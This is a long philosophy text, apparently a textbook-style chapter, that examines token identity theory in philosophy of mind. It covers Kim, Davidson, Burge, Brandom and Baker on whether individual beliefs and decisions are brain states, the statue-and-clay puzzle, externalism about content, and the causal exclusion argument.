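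Under Kim's rule, the decision to go home is the neural event only if deciding to go home is the same property as the neural property N, which is type identity. If different brains can realise the same decision in different ways, as Putnam argued, these are different properties, so the rule implies that the decision isn't the neural event. Davidson saw this consequence and treated it as a reason to reject the rule.

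Kim's distinction between the property that makes up an event and the event's other properties may offer a way round this problem. For example, Brutus's stabbing of Caesar has the property of happening in Rome, but isn't made up of it. Someone could say that the woman's having N at noon is the event, and that being a decision is one of its further properties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Events* (2002) makes the related point that "Caesar's death" and "Caesar's violent death" could both name his having the same property, which the second phrase describes more fully.

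This would preserve token identity, but we would need a reason to think that N makes up the event and deciding doesn't. Kim suggests choosing the properties that a theory uses to state its regularities. He allows the theory to be a common-sense one, so deciding seems to qualify as well as N does.

### Schneider on instances of properties

Many philosophers gave up Davidson's account of events and restated token identity in terms closer to Kim's. According to *Non-Reductive Physicalism Cannot Appeal to Token Identity* (Schneider, 2011), the thesis now usually means that every instance of a mental property is an instance of a physical property. An instance is a particular thing's having the property at a particular time.

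This thesis is meant to suit non-reductive physicalists, who think that mental properties depend on physical properties but aren't identical with them. Schneider argues that they can't accept it, whatever properties turn out to be.

Suppose first that properties are universals, which many things can share, as all ripe tomatoes share the property of being red. Let M be a mental property and P a different, physical one. Schneider considers three views about what makes a property the property it is:

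- **An inner nature that doesn't depend on what the property does.** Every instance of M then has M's nature, and every instance of P has P's. Since these natures differ, no instance of M can be an instance of P.
- **All of its causal powers.** M and P must then differ in at least one power. An instance of one has this power and an instance of the other lacks it, so by Leibniz's Law they are two instances.
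- **Only some of its causal powers.** One instance could now have all the powers essential to M and all those essential to P. But Schneider finds it bizarre that the same power should be both essential and inessential to the nature of one instance.

Properties might instead be tropes, which things don't share. The redness of one tomato is then a different trope from the redness of the next. A mental kind is a set of tropes that resemble each other, each of which could be physical. Token identity is then possible, but Schneider says it becomes a reductive view, because "mental" and "physical" are just two ways of sorting the same physical tropes.

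The argument about universals assumes that an instance can't have the natures of two different properties, which is doubtful. Scarlet and red are different properties, since a crimson scarf is red without being scarlet. But a scarlet tomato's being red plausibly just is its being scarlet. If so, one instance can belong to two properties, and an instance of a mental property might also be an instance of a more specific physical one.

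Schneider's objection to the third view seems the weakest. A knife can be a birthday present, even though a blade is essential to being a knife and not to being a birthday present. Similarly, one thing could be an instance of both P and M, even if a power is essential to being an instance of P and not to being an instance of M.

The argument about tropes is more persuasive, but it may not matter much to someone like Fodor, who mainly wanted to show that psychology classifies events in ways that physics doesn't. He could accept that each mental trope is a physical trope and keep that claim. Schneider also allows that mental tropes would have effects, because they would be physical tropes. Fodor would have to stop calling his view "non-reductive" but could keep most of it.

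### Passengers and persons

Davidson and Kim could agree about everything that happened in a burgled house and still disagree about how many events occurred. Brandom suspects that neither is wrong. He is developing Putnam's doubt about whether "token identity" has a clear definition.

The logician Gottlob Frege noticed that if you point at a pack of cards and ask "How many?", the answer could be one pack, four suits or fifty-two cards, depending on what you want counted. To count cards, you need a rule for which things are cards and a rule for when this card and that card are the same one. Words like "thing" come with no rule of the second kind, and in Brandom's view "event" comes with only part of one. Events that happen at different times are different events, but the word alone doesn't determine whether what happens at one time is one event or two. Davidson and Kim complete the rule in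 different ways.

If Brandom is right, "the decision and the neural event are the same event" may be true if we complete the rule one way and false if we complete it another. Token identity would then depend partly on a choice about how to count. Davidson noticed that Quine's rule, though clear, gives us no way to count objects, whereas we can count tables quite well with a vaguer rule.

Brandom also argues that things of two kinds can be identical only if both kinds have the same criterion of identity. Cats and mammals share a criterion, since if this cat is the same mammal as that one, it must also be the same cat. But when Brandom flew to Portland one week and to Washington the next, the airline counted two passengers, although only one person flew. The passenger to Portland was the same person as the passenger to Washington but not the same passenger, so Brandom concludes that passengers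 aren't, strictly speaking, persons. "The tall woman is the most important person in the room" meets his condition because both descriptions pick out a person.

His main argument for the general principle is about what a thing could have survived, and it resembles a well-known argument that a statue isn't identical with its clay. But the passenger example already raises a problem for token identity, because if psychologists and neuroscientists count events by different rules, some of their events won't match up.

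One could reply that the example is only a quirk of airline statistics, and that different totals don't always show that there are different things. Brandom admits that he can correctly step forward if a loudspeaker calls for the passenger to Portland. Perhaps a passenger is simply a person, and the airline counts each person once for every flight. "Two passengers" would then be short for saying that people took two flights, and we wouldn't need to believe in passengers as well as persons.

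In notes written two weeks later, Brandom accepts that his argument may not work against Davidson. On his reading, Davidson treats every true description of an event as essential to it, so the event couldn't have been different in any way, and it makes no sense to ask what changes it could have survived. But Brandom wonders what token identity then adds to global supervenience. The two claims still differ in content, since only token identity is about individual decisions, though without a usable criterion of identity, it is hard to see what evidence could support token identity and not just supervenience.

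### How many beliefs?

A decision happens at a particular time, which at least narrows the search for a matching brain event, but a belief can last for years. Brandom believes the Washington Monument is 555 feet tall, and asks whether his belief today is the same token as his belief yesterday. This question is especially hard to answer if, in between, he forgot that he had any view on the subject and remembered only when he read something he had once written. He may have had one belief all along, or he may have lost it and gained another just like it.

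As with events, we have part of a rule for telling beliefs apart. Your belief and mine are different tokens, and Brandom says that beliefs with different contents are different beliefs. But we can't tell from this when one person's belief has ended and another with the same content has begun.

Marcus concludes in *Why There Are No Token States* that there are no token beliefs. He starts from a difference between events and states. If a woman takes thirty seconds to cross a street, she hasn't crossed it during the first ten. But if she believes all afternoon that the shop is shut, she believes it during every part of the afternoon. We can ask how many times she crossed, because a crossing is a complete unit, but we ask how long she has had a belief.

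According to Marcus, people who ask how many times a jelly has been liquid, or how many times someone has wanted to punch a colleague, are counting events rather than states, such as the times the jelly melted or the moments when the person pictured the punch. If he is right, there are no token beliefs for brain states to be identical with. He doesn't think this refutes every form of physicalism, since people who have beliefs could still live in an entirely physical world.

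A defender of token identity can answer that we often count things by first dividing them into units, as when we count buckets of water. Similarly, we could count spells of believing, where a spell lasts as long as one person believes one thing without a break. The woman has one belief if she naps and two if she stops believing for a minute. If she forgets, the count depends on whether she still believed it at the time. She probably did if a simple question would have reminded her, and probably didn't if she had to learn it again from a notice.

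Marcus objects that this borrows a rule from events, since a spell begins when she gains the belief and ends when she loses it. That seems acceptable, because a borrowed rule still lets us count. The bigger problem is that a neuroscientist may count differently. Suppose that the woman's brain stores what she read in a memory trace, and that a trace lasts only as long as the same cells store it:

| What happens | Spells of believing | Memory traces |
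|---|---|---|
| She takes a nap | One | One |
| She doubts the notice for a minute, then trusts it again | Two | One, if the trace stays in place |
| Her brain moves the memory to other cells while she goes on believing | One | Two |

If the numbers differ, her beliefs can't all be identical with traces. The defender could instead identify her belief that the shop is shut with whatever condition of her brain makes it true that she believes this, for exactly as long as it does so. The numbers would then have to match. But a neuroscientist would have to find out what the woman believes before being able to say when that condition begins and ends, and Haugeland could accept that the condition exists without calling it her belief.

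The token theorist's best reply is probably that we can discover particular identities without first having a general rule. Scientists found out that lightning is an electric discharge without first agreeing on a criterion of identity for events, and Bennett thinks the idea of such criteria is confused. Even Davidson allowed that logic, physics or "almost anything else" could help to show that two descriptions name one event. On this view, neuroscientists should look for physical states they can count independently, then see whether these begin and end when beliefs do.

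This plan is reasonable, but the comparison with lightning is less helpful than it seems because, as Brandom points out, lightning and electric discharge are a case of type identity. Once scientists knew which kind of discharge lightning was, they knew what to look for in every flash. Someone who rejects type identity has to look for the matching brain state separately for each belief, and it may be of a different kind each time. That might be possible for a sudden decision. For a belief that someone has half forgotten over the years, we don't yet have a good way to count either beliefs or brain states.

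## Could the same brain state have been a different belief?

We may not need a way of counting beliefs to show that they aren't brain states. If one thing could have survived an event that would have destroyed another, then by Leibniz's Law they are two things. Several arguments against token identity have this form, comparing what could have been true of a belief with what could have been true of the brain state that goes with it.

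### The statue and the clay

The best-known example is about a statue rather than a mind. The philosopher Allan Gibbard imagines a sculptor who makes a clay figure of Goliath in two halves and then presses them together. This simultaneously creates a new statue, which Gibbard calls "Goliath", and a new lump of clay, which he calls "Lumpl". The next day the sculptor smashes the statue to bits, destroying both it and the lump.

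The statue Goliath and the lump of clay Lumpl occupied the same place for exactly the same period. But squashing the clay into a ball while it was still wet would have destroyed Goliath and not Lumpl. They differ in what they could have survived, so they aren't identical.

An identity theorist will find this argument harder to answer than one about how long things last. When a loop on a display lasted less time than its points, the theorist could choose a sum of points that started and stopped with the loop. Goliath and Lumpl already start and stop together, so choosing a different period won't help.

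Brandom uses the same reasoning against functionalists who say every valve is identical with some piece of metal. Someone could take the metal out of an engine and exhibit it as a work of art. The piece of metal would survive this, but Brandom thinks the valve would not, because nothing is a valve unless it regulates a flow. This example is less convincing than the statue, since a spare valve in a drawer still seems to be a valve.

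Such arguments might seem to prove too much. In 2006, when Brandom was writing, George W. Bush was the president of the United States. Bush could have lost the election and not been president, but the president could not have failed to be president. It would be silly to conclude that Bush wasn't the president. The argument fails because "the president" first refers to a particular man and then to whoever holds the office. Gibbard avoids this mistake by using the names "Lumpl" and "Goliath", which refer to the same lump and the same statue whatever we imagine happening to them.

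### Quine's objection

W.V. Quine's deeper objection was that what a thing could or must be depends on how we describe it. Mathematicians are necessarily good with numbers but need not have two legs, and Quine supposed the reverse was true of cyclists. If a man is both a mathematician and a cyclist, Quine thought it made no sense to ask which of these features he must have regardless of how we describe him.

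If this is right, whether something "could have survived squashing" depends on how we think of it, just as whether someone "is known to hiccup in lectures" depends on whether we think of them as the professor or as the dean. A difference in what Goliath and Lumpl could survive would then show only that we have two ways of describing one thing.

Brandom replies that Quine's example depends on a logical slip. With □ for "necessarily", the reasoning about the mathematician is:

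- □(he is a mathematician → he is good with numbers)
- He is a mathematician.
- So □(he is good with numbers).

The conclusion doesn't follow. We would need the premise that he is necessarily a mathematician, which is false because he could have chosen another career. So he isn't necessarily good with numbers, however we describe him.

This deals with the example, but Quine's objection has a better version, and Gibbard himself held something like it. He thought that Goliath and Lumpl were one thing, and that what it could have survived depends on whether we think of it as a statue or as a lump. Similarly, one man can be tall for a jockey and short for a basketball player.

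Brandom answers that there is no single thing to think of both as a statue and as a lump. A name picks something out only if it comes with a criterion of identity, and statues and lumps have different criteria. This is his main argument that identical things must share a criterion, and he thinks it shows that Davidson's theory is false. "Water is H2O" meets this requirement, because nothing could destroy the water in a bucket and leave the H2O.

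This requirement has a serious drawback, as Brandom recognizes. Suppose surgeons could in principle move someone's brain into another body, so that the person survived and the original human animal did not. Then no person is identical with any human being, even if nobody ever performs the operation. Anyone who finds this conclusion unbelievable has a reason to prefer Gibbard's view.

### Burge's argument

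The statue is only an analogy for belief. To use it against token identity, we need something that could have been true of a brain event but not of the thought that is supposedly identical to it. The philosopher Tyler Burge argued that the thought's content provides this difference.

In *Individualism and the mental*, Burge (1979) describes a patient who has had arthritis for years and has many true beliefs about it, for instance that the arthritis in his wrists hurts more than the arthritis in his ankles. He tells his doctor he is afraid it has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, so it can't occur there. The patient is surprised but accepts this, and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh. It seems he was thinking about arthritis all along and had a false belief about it.

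Next, Burge imagines the patient living through exactly the same physical events in a different community. He has the same illnesses and sensations, hears and says the same words, and the same things happen in his brain. But the people around him use "arthritis" for a wider range of ailments, including the one in his thigh. We can call this wider range "tarthritis". Nobody he has met has a word for arthritis alone, so it is hard to see how he could have got the idea of it. When he says "I have arthritis in my thigh", he expresses a true belief about tarthritis.

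If Burge is right, what someone believes does not supervene locally, since the patient's beliefs would have been different while everything inside him stayed the same. To reach a conclusion about identity, we need a further premise, which is the third step in a reconstruction by Gibbons:

1. Let b be the event in the patient's brain that goes with his thought that he has arthritis in his thigh.
2. In the other community, b would have occurred, but he would not have had a thought with that content.
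3. No thought could have occurred with a different content from the one it has.
4. So b is not his thought.

In *Modest Dualism*, a chapter of Koons and Bealer's collection *The Waning of Materialism* (2010), Burge still considers this argument "decisive".

The surroundings that matter can also be physical. Putnam's story of a distant planet without H2O has a flaw, because human bodies contain a lot of water, so nobody there could be your exact double. Burge's *Other Bodies* (1982) points out that using aluminium instead avoids this problem. Two people who have never swallowed any could be exactly alike inside, even if one lives among aluminium pans and the other among pans of a different metal that looks the same.

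Not everyone accepts the arthritis case. Michael McKinsey, for example, denies it shows that the contents of beliefs always depend on the believer's community. But rejecting the case doesn't help the identity theorist much. As Gibbons argues, on almost any theory a brain event has its content because of its relations to other things, such as the senses, behaviour or the rest of the brain. The event could have occurred without those relations. So if a thought could not have had a different content, it isn't a brain event, even if its content doesn't depend on the community.

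Saul Kripke had already used a parallel argument about pain. Buchanan and Grzankowski discuss it alongside Burge's in *The Essence of the Mental*. Suppose someone identifies a particular pain of Jones's with a state of Jones's brain. It seems that brain state could have existed without Jones feeling anything. But that pain could not have existed without being a pain, so the two are distinct.

The argument about pain and the argument about thoughts have different weak points. It is very hard to believe that an agonising pain might have been painless, but an identity theorist can doubt that exactly the same brain state could have occurred without pain. In the argument about thoughts, it is easy to accept that the same brain event could have occurred among people who used a word differently. The doubtful premise is that a thought could not have had a different content.

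### Is its content essential to a thought?

Burge supports this premise by appealing to how we ordinarily tell thoughts apart. If two descriptions of thoughts differ in the thinker, the time or the content, we take them to describe different thoughts.

Gibbons replies that a rule for telling things apart doesn't show what they could have been. Perhaps physical objects are the same if they are in the same place at the same time, but this table could still have been in another room. The rule about thoughts also includes the time, and we don't usually suppose that a thought had to occur when it did. A detective might say, "It suddenly struck me that something was out of place on the piano. If that had happened a few seconds later, the thief would have escaped." The detective seems to be talking about one thought, which could have come slightly later.

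*Content Essentialism* (David 2002) gives another explanation of why the premise seems obvious. It sounds absurd to say that the belief that flies are insects could have been the belief that apples are nice to eat, because "belief" often refers to what someone believes, which is the same for everyone who believes it. If you and I both think that flies are insects, we say we have "the same belief". What we both believe could not have had a different content, because it is a content. We learn nothing from this about the particular state that one of us is in, which we hardly ever mention in ordinary talk.

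We also have to avoid the mistake that Brandom found in Quine's example. Necessarily, any husband of Mary's is married to her, but it doesn't follow that the man she married had to marry her. Similarly, any belief that flies are insects must be about flies, but it doesn't follow that the state which is in fact that belief had to be about flies.

Burge anticipated a comparison between thoughts and written sentences, which could have meant something else. He replies in a footnote that we can identify a written sentence without knowing its meaning, and that an identity theorist can't assume without argument that the same is true of thoughts. His reply is fair, because we can't point to a thought as we can to ink on a page.

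The premise therefore depends partly on whether beliefs have vehicles. If Fodor is right, a belief involves an inner sentence, and that sentence could presumably have meant something different. If Davidson is right that we can specify beliefs only by their contents, it is much less clear what would make a belief with a different content the same belief. Burge's argument is therefore stronger against identity theorists who don't believe in vehicles than against those who do.

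In *Burge's Dualism*, Kobes gives a version of the argument that doesn't rely on claims about what could have happened. On his account, a thought's relations to things in the world, such as arthritis or aluminium, are part of what makes it the thought it is. Neuroscientists don't identify brain events by relations of that kind, so the thought and the brain event have different natures. Burge agrees with this version and thinks it was implicit in his own. But an identity theorist who believes that contents are contingent will also deny that they belong to a thought's nature, so the two sides still disagree about whether the same thought could have had a different content.

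David adds that dualists have no easier time than physicalists explaining why a state's content should be essential to it. Descartes thought that someone who believes there is a cow in the meadow is inwardly assenting to an immaterial idea of a cow, but this doesn't explain why that same idea couldn't have represented flies on a wall.

### What if the content is contingent?

Identity theorists can therefore reject Burge's third premise. Fred Feldman did so for pain in 1974, in reply to Kripke. He held that certain brain events are pains because of the laws of nature, which could have been different. Under different laws, the same events would have occurred without being pains.

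Gibbons defends a similar view of thoughts by comparing them with weddings. Suppose a minister who was ordained by post conducts a wedding ceremony. If the company that sent the certificate is genuine, the ceremony is a legal wedding. If the company is a fraud, everyone in the church may say, do and believe the same things, but no legal wedding takes place. Plausibly, the same ceremony could have been legally valid or not, depending on something that happened elsewhere. A thought could likewise be an event in someone's head that might have had a different content.

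The patient's thought is false, but in the other community the same thought would have been true, even though his thigh would have been in the same condition. This may seem to make truth mysterious. Gibbons answers with the sentence "George Bush is the President of the US in 1992", which could have been false because Bush had lost the election or because the words meant that snow is green. Similarly, the patient's thought would have been true because it would have meant something different.

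He also thinks the view fits a common intuition. Suppose you look at a table and think that it is brown. Many people feel you could have had the very same thought even if the table had never existed and you had only seemed to see one. Yet the thought would not then have been about that table. These claims can both be true if the same thought would have had a different content or none.

Buchanan and Grzankowski ask whether a person's particular belief about Carla could have been about somebody else or about nothing. They find it obvious that it couldn't, just as the pain in your back could not have been painless. A theory that implies otherwise has a serious problem in the case of pain. The problem seems less serious for beliefs, because people have few firm opinions about what a particular belief state might have been.

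Thoughts could also have their contents essentially and still be physical. Burge's argument concerns events in the brain. David points out that a belief might be a larger physical state that includes both the brain and the relevant surroundings. That state would not have existed in the other community, so the argument doesn't apply to it. The patient's thought would then include dictionaries, doctors and perhaps several centuries of medicine. Gibbons objects that we don't describe weddings this way. A wedding may depend on a long legal history, but it still starts at noon and takes place in a church.

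### A change of belief with no change in the brain

*Externalism and identity* (Drai, 2003) partly supports those who think that contents are contingent. Drai argues that Burge's cases refute the familiar versions of supervenience, which she calls difference-supervenience, but that token identity doesn't entail any of these. The cases alone therefore don't refute token identity.

But Drai thinks token identity does entail another version of supervenience, change-supervenience, and offers a further thought experiment modelled on Burge's to refute it. If the thought experiment succeeds, token identity is false too.

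Changes are events, so if every mental event is a physical event, every mental change is also a physical change. A single mental change with no matching physical change would therefore refute token identity, without relying on the disputed premise that contents are essential.

Suppose that, in the arthritis case, doctors in the patient's country slowly begin to use "arthritis" for the wider range of ailments, and dictionaries adopt the new usage. The patient never hears about it. After some years he presumably believes that he has tarthritis in his thigh, just as he would if he had always lived among people who used the word that way. What he believes has changed, but the new usage need not have changed anything in his brain.

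An identity theorist can reply that the patient has changed only in the way a man does when his sister gives birth and he becomes an uncle. Nothing has to happen to the man himself. On this view, no mental event has taken place in the patient, so the theorist doesn't have to identify one with a brain event. The physical change was in what other people say and write.

This seems a reasonable answer, although it is awkward for Davidson. His argument for token identity covers events such as coming to believe something. If the patient can acquire a new belief without any mental event in him, coming to believe something isn't always an event in the believer.

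### Constitution without identity

Materialists who find Burge and Kripke convincing can also accept the conclusion and deny that it matters, as Richard Boyd did in 1980. Buchanan and Grzankowski quote him as saying that materialists and dualists are divided over composition rather than identity. A dualist thinks that brain states merely accompany mental states. If brain states make up mental states, as the clay makes up the statue, materialism is true whether or not the two are identical.

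This view has much in its favor. Nobody who concludes that Goliath isn't identical with Lumpl suspects that Goliath is partly immaterial. What a thing constitutes can also depend on its history and surroundings. The same block of marble could have constituted a different statue, or none at all, if its history had been different. In the same way, the event in the patient's brain could constitute a thought about arthritis in one community and a thought about tharthritis in another. We can therefore accept that each thought has its content essentially without having to find a brain event that has that content essentially.

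The view also handles replacement well. A statue is still the same statue after a museum gives it a new arm. Similarly, if someone's brain moves a memory to different cells while she goes on believing that the shop is shut, we can say that she has one belief, made up first of one memory trace and then of another. Boyd goes further and allows that the same mental event could have had a different physical make-up. This is hard to combine with token identity, but it seems right if, say, a few neurons could have fired a moment later without changing what the person was thinking.

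Buchanan and Grzankowski are sympathetic but not satisfied. They say that if physicalism is true, a statue must be a physical thing, and we ought to be able to say which one. They don't think it is enough to answer that the statue is identical with itself and with nothing else. Boyd's supporters may wonder why not, since if asked which piece of clay the statue Goliath is, they can say that it is a statue made from a piece of clay, not a piece of clay itself. They do need to explain why two things with all the same parts can differ in what they could survive. For statues, the explanation presumably has something to do with what sculptors and the rest of us care about, but it is harder to say what it would be for beliefs.

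Burge also rejects Boyd's position, though he thinks it the least implausible kind of materialism. He points out that scientists take one thing to be composed of others when this explains something. For example, chemists explain how molecules interact by describing how their atoms do, but psychologists don't explain a piece of reasoning by describing the physical parts of each thought. The Battle of Hastings, like a thought, depends on its surroundings to be the event it is. But it is plainly made up of men and horses moving about, and we identify it partly by those parts, which we don't do with thoughts.

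To test constitution, Kobes imagines an "archangel" with unlimited powers of calculation who knows every fact about fundamental physics. If the archangel could pick out the neural events that make up each of a person's thoughts before working out what the person thinks, constitution is a good theory. If it first had to interpret the person, as we do, and could only then look for matching neural events, Kobes concludes that the theory is false.

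Burge doubts that failing the test would show this. He suspects the archangel would also need the concepts of biology to find the physical parts of living things, and those parts certainly exist. If he is right, constitution could be true even if nobody could identify a belief's neural basis without knowing what the belief was. That would make constitution easier to defend, but it would be harder to say what evidence could count against it.

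The test also shows that Boyd, like the identity theorists he disagrees with, needs a physical state for each belief, because he thinks the belief is made of that state. Haugeland would say there may be no such state.

### Many things in one place

Buchanan and Grzankowski want to keep both token identity and essential contents. They agree with Burge that the patient's thought isn't the neural event b, but they think many other physical things are in the same place and the thought is one of them.

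Their reason is that it would be arbitrary to stop at one. They compare this to the question of when a hook, a line and a pole become a fishing rod. As someone tightens the knots, a new object doesn't seem to appear at any particular millimetre, and some philosophers conclude that the three things made up an object all along. Similarly, if a thing has five independent properties, two essentially and three contingently, it is hard to find a principled reason to deny that another thing in the same place has three of them essentially and two contingently. Five properties can be divided into essential and contingent in 2⁵ = 32 ways, and the same reasoning applies to each.

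They then borrow an idea from the philosopher Kit Fine. The written word "cat" could have meant something else, or nothing. But if we consider the word as something with its actual history and use, and treat these as part of what it is, that thing could not have existed without meaning cats. Fine calls such things qua-objects, from the Latin for "as". A qua-object is in the same place as the ordinary thing it is based on, and exists only while that thing has the relevant property.

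The neural event b has some property that gives it its content, such as being connected in the right way with arthritis and with people who talk about it. The patient's thought is b-as-having-that-property. In the other community, b would have occurred without that property, so the thought would not have existed. The thought therefore has its content essentially, as Burge requires. It is also physical, provided that b and the property are, and it is located in the patient's head.

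If the event b and the thought are two things, the patient might seem to have two thoughts where we expected one, because b also represents, though only contingently, that he has arthritis in his thigh. Buchanan and Grzankowski discuss a chair and the particles that make it up, which would also be two things. Each weighs eight pounds, but together they don't weigh sixteen, because they share a single weight. The two authors can presumably say something similar about content. If b and the thought share a single case of representing, the duplication is not a problem.

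They admit that their view has other drawbacks. On the simple version, no thought could have existed without the exact neural event it is based on, and none could survive the loss of an electron. Fine has suggested joining many qua-objects into one that can change its parts over time, but they leave the details for later work. They also accept that they need to say more about whether the extra property contributes to what a thought causes.

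Their argument also can't show that there is a suitable neural event for every belief, because it starts from a neural event that already has the content, at least contingently, and then finds something in the same place that has it essentially. They identify the thought with this second thing. Because the content is essential to it, neuroscience could not pick it out in its own terms, so Haugeland could accept that it exists.

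## Can beliefs cause behaviour if they are not internal states?

Many people accept token identity because it explains how beliefs and desires can cause behaviour, and none of these arguments addresses that reason. Suppose a woman wants some water, believes the glass on her desk contains some, and reaches for it. Her desire and belief seem to have made her hand move. Her hand moved because muscles contracted, and the muscles contracted because of signals from her brain. If her desire and belief weren't internal states in this causal chain, it is hard to see how they could have had any effect.

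*Intentionality and Naturalism* (Stich and Laurence 1994) quotes Fodor's remark that if his wanting isn't literally responsible for his reaching, then practically everything he believes is false and "it's the end of the world". The philosopher Fred Dretske doesn't see why beliefs and desires would be worth having if they made no difference to behaviour. He thinks some people would then lose their only reason for believing that beliefs and desires exist.

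Stich and Laurence doubt that so much is at stake. If a sculpture by Picasso falls on Henry and kills him, it is literally true that an original Picasso killed him. This holds even though an exact copy would have killed him too, and the sculpture is a Picasso because of its history, not its present physical condition. In the same way, a belief could literally cause someone to speak even if its content depended partly on things outside the speaker's head.

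That seems right, but in Henry's case a heavy object falls on him. The example helps people who think that a belief is an inner event whose content depends on its surroundings. It is much less help to people who think there may be no inner item at all.

Stich and Laurence have another suggestion that helps both groups. They describe a class containing everyone who could possibly believe that the glass contains water, plus all exact physical doubles of those people, whatever the doubles believe. Belonging to this class depends only on a person's internal physical condition. If the content of the belief turned out to cause nothing, we could use membership of the class as a substitute. Membership is a property of the whole person, so it doesn't require a separate state for each belief. But the members might have very little in common physically, and then it would be odd to call their membership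 a cause.

### The exclusion argument

Kim's version of this worry resembles the short argument for token identity that doesn't mention strict laws. Applied to the woman and her glass, it goes like this:

1. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause.
2. The movement of her hand is a physical event, so some physical event, presumably in her brain, was enough to cause it.
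3. Our movements do not regularly have two separate causes, each of which would have been enough.
4. So either her wanting water was that physical event, or it did not cause her hand to move.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* (2003) gives the usual reason for accepting the first step. Physicists have found the causes of a huge range of physical events without ever mentioning a non-physical mind. They can't yet explain everything, but we have little reason to expect that non-physical minds will explain the rest. People also appeal to the conservation of energy, which is less convincing because the conservation laws don't specify what kinds of energy there are.

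The third step allows occasional exceptions. Two boys might throw stones at a window at the same moment, each hard enough to break it. But it would be an extraordinary coincidence if every action had two causes like this, each sufficient on its own.

Kim applies the same reasoning to cases where one mental event causes another, such as thirst leading to a decision. According to *Review of Kim*, he adds the premise that the mental supervenes on the physical, and concludes that only mental events that are physical events can influence other mental events.

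Someone who rejects token identity can question the word "separate". *Kim on Causal Exclusion 2* quotes Kim as saying that an event can have at most one complete and independent explanation. But if physical facts fix what the woman wants, her wanting water isn't independent of what happens in her brain. Similarly, in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man steps on someone's toe. He and his foot both cause the discomfort, and nobody thinks this is a coincidence.

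This removes the coincidence but leaves part of the worry. The foot does the pressing, and the man hurts her only because his foot does. Kim's supporters can say that wanting water likewise counts as a cause only because of what the brain does, and contributes nothing itself.

The argument may also prove too much. The brain event consists of chemical events, which consist of events among particles. In *Do Causal Powers Drain Away?*, Block (2003) asks whether Kim's reasoning would make all causation above the level of fundamental physics an illusion. If so, nerve signals wouldn't move hands and stones wouldn't break windows. Many philosophers take this as a sign that something is wrong with the argument. Others reply that even if we are sure such causation happens, we still need to know how it works.

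### Does token identity solve the problem?

Identity theorists can reply to Kim that the woman's wanting water was the event in her brain, but this may not be enough. An event has many properties, and usually only some of them matter to a particular effect. If a soprano's high note shatters a glass, it does so because of its pitch and loudness, not because of the meaning of the word she is singing. Likewise, the event in the woman's brain may have moved her hand because of its electrical and chemical properties, and not because it was a desire for water.

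From 1980 onwards, several critics raised this objection to Davidson's view. If every cause falls under a strict law without mental terms, it looks as though only an event's physical properties can matter to what it causes. Mental events would still be causes, but their being mental would make no difference to what they cause.

Davidson's main reply, in "Thinking Causes" (1993), was that events cause things and properties don't. The event in the woman's brain moved her hand, but not because of any property it had. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, on his view, asking which of an event's properties gave it its effect is like asking whether it had that effect because we described it in English or in German. *How to be Psychologically Relevant* defends the same position, arguing that people who bring properties into the causal relation confuse causing something with explaining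 it.

Kim and others objected that this does not address their question. They agreed that the event caused the movement, but asked whether its being a desire for water had anything to do with it. Davidson can insist that this is a question about explanation, but it is still a good question, since we do think that she reached for the glass because she wanted water.

Davidson also used supervenience to reply to those who insist on talking about properties. He argued that if two events differ mentally, they must also differ physically, and physical differences affect what events cause. Mental properties therefore make a difference to what events cause.

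This reply is weak. Suppose every car has a perfectly accurate speedometer. Two cars with different readings must then be travelling at different speeds, and speed affects how far a car travels after the driver brakes. But the reading itself doesn't affect that distance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly objects that Davidson has the dependence backwards. We normally expect the physical difference to account for the mental one.

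Ernest LePore and Barry Loewer tried a different defence in 1987. They pointed out that the woman wouldn't have reached for the glass if the event hadn't been a desire for water. Loose generalisations about what thirsty people do are enough to support this claim.

A critic can propose a harder test. If the event had kept all its physical properties and lost only the property of being a desire for water, her hand would presumably still have moved. LePore and Loewer accept this but say that the same is true in reverse. If she had still wanted water but the physical basis of the desire had been somewhat different, she would still have reached for the glass. So if the harder test shows that mental properties are irrelevant, it shows that physical properties are too.

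Louise Antony objected that Davidson can't use the second half of this reply. If there are no strict laws about the mind, she argued, nothing determines what a desire would have caused if its physical basis had been different. That seems too strong, since we are often confident about what a thirsty person would do without knowing much about their brain. But the reply depends on facts about what people would do, and someone who doesn't believe in inner states can appeal to those facts too.

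### Two kinds of "because"

Gilbert Ryle, one of the philosophers who connected belief with dispositions, showed in 1949 how "because" can be ambiguous. We can say that a pane of glass broke because a stone hit it, or that it broke because it was brittle. The stone's impact is an event that produced the break, while brittleness is a standing fact about the glass, without which the same blow wouldn't have broken it. Ryle thought that explaining behaviour by belief is like explaining the break by brittleness.

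In *Beliefs as inner causes*, Curry (2018) defends Ryle with Ned Hall's distinction between two kinds of causation, production and dependence. One event produces another if it helps to bring it about, as the stone did. One event depends on another if it wouldn't have happened without the other. People who deny that beliefs are inner states can easily accept that behaviour depends on beliefs, but Fodor's worry is about production.

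Davidson agreed that beliefs are dispositions and so can't produce actions by themselves. On his careful version of the view, when we explain an action by citing a belief, we indirectly refer to an event, such as noticing or remembering something.

Curry argues that nobody has shown that we ordinarily think of beliefs as things inside people that push them into action. He cites experiments from 2010 by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo, in which a result depended on what two people had each deliberately done, but only one of them had produced it by passing something on to it. Participants rated the two people as causes to about the same degree, which suggests that we care more about dependence than production when we judge deliberate acts. However, the experiments are evidence about how people think, and people could be wrong about what moves them. *Rethinking Folk Realism About Beliefs* suggests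 that we talk as if beliefs were separate causes because we have to divide up a complicated understanding of someone to put it into words.

### Baker's practical test

Baker, who holds that a belief is a state of the whole person, thinks it is a mistake to demand that causes and effects be identified with particular physical events. Baker (1995), in *How beliefs explain*, points out that people will pay millions for causal explanations of things such as child abuse, the growth of a deficit or working-class voters' desertion of a political party, and that nobody insists on such an identification before accepting an explanation. She thinks we should give up any theory of causation that rules out explanations we need and successfully use.

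She replaces them with a test for causal explanation, which she thinks explanations by belief easily pass. Her approach belongs to a family of theories on which causes are things that make a difference, and *Mental Causation by Counterfactual Dependence* counts Baker among the philosophers who explain mental causation in this way. We might say, for example, that the woman wouldn't have reached for the glass if she hadn't believed that it contained water. This is true if she doesn't reach for it in the possible situations most like the actual one except that she lacks the belief. We can often tell this by knowing her, without knowing anything about her brain.

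Baker adds that even if beliefs were brain states, that wouldn't be why they explain what people do. *Belief without reification* (1995), the next chapter of her book, says that believing something is an irreducible fact about a person.

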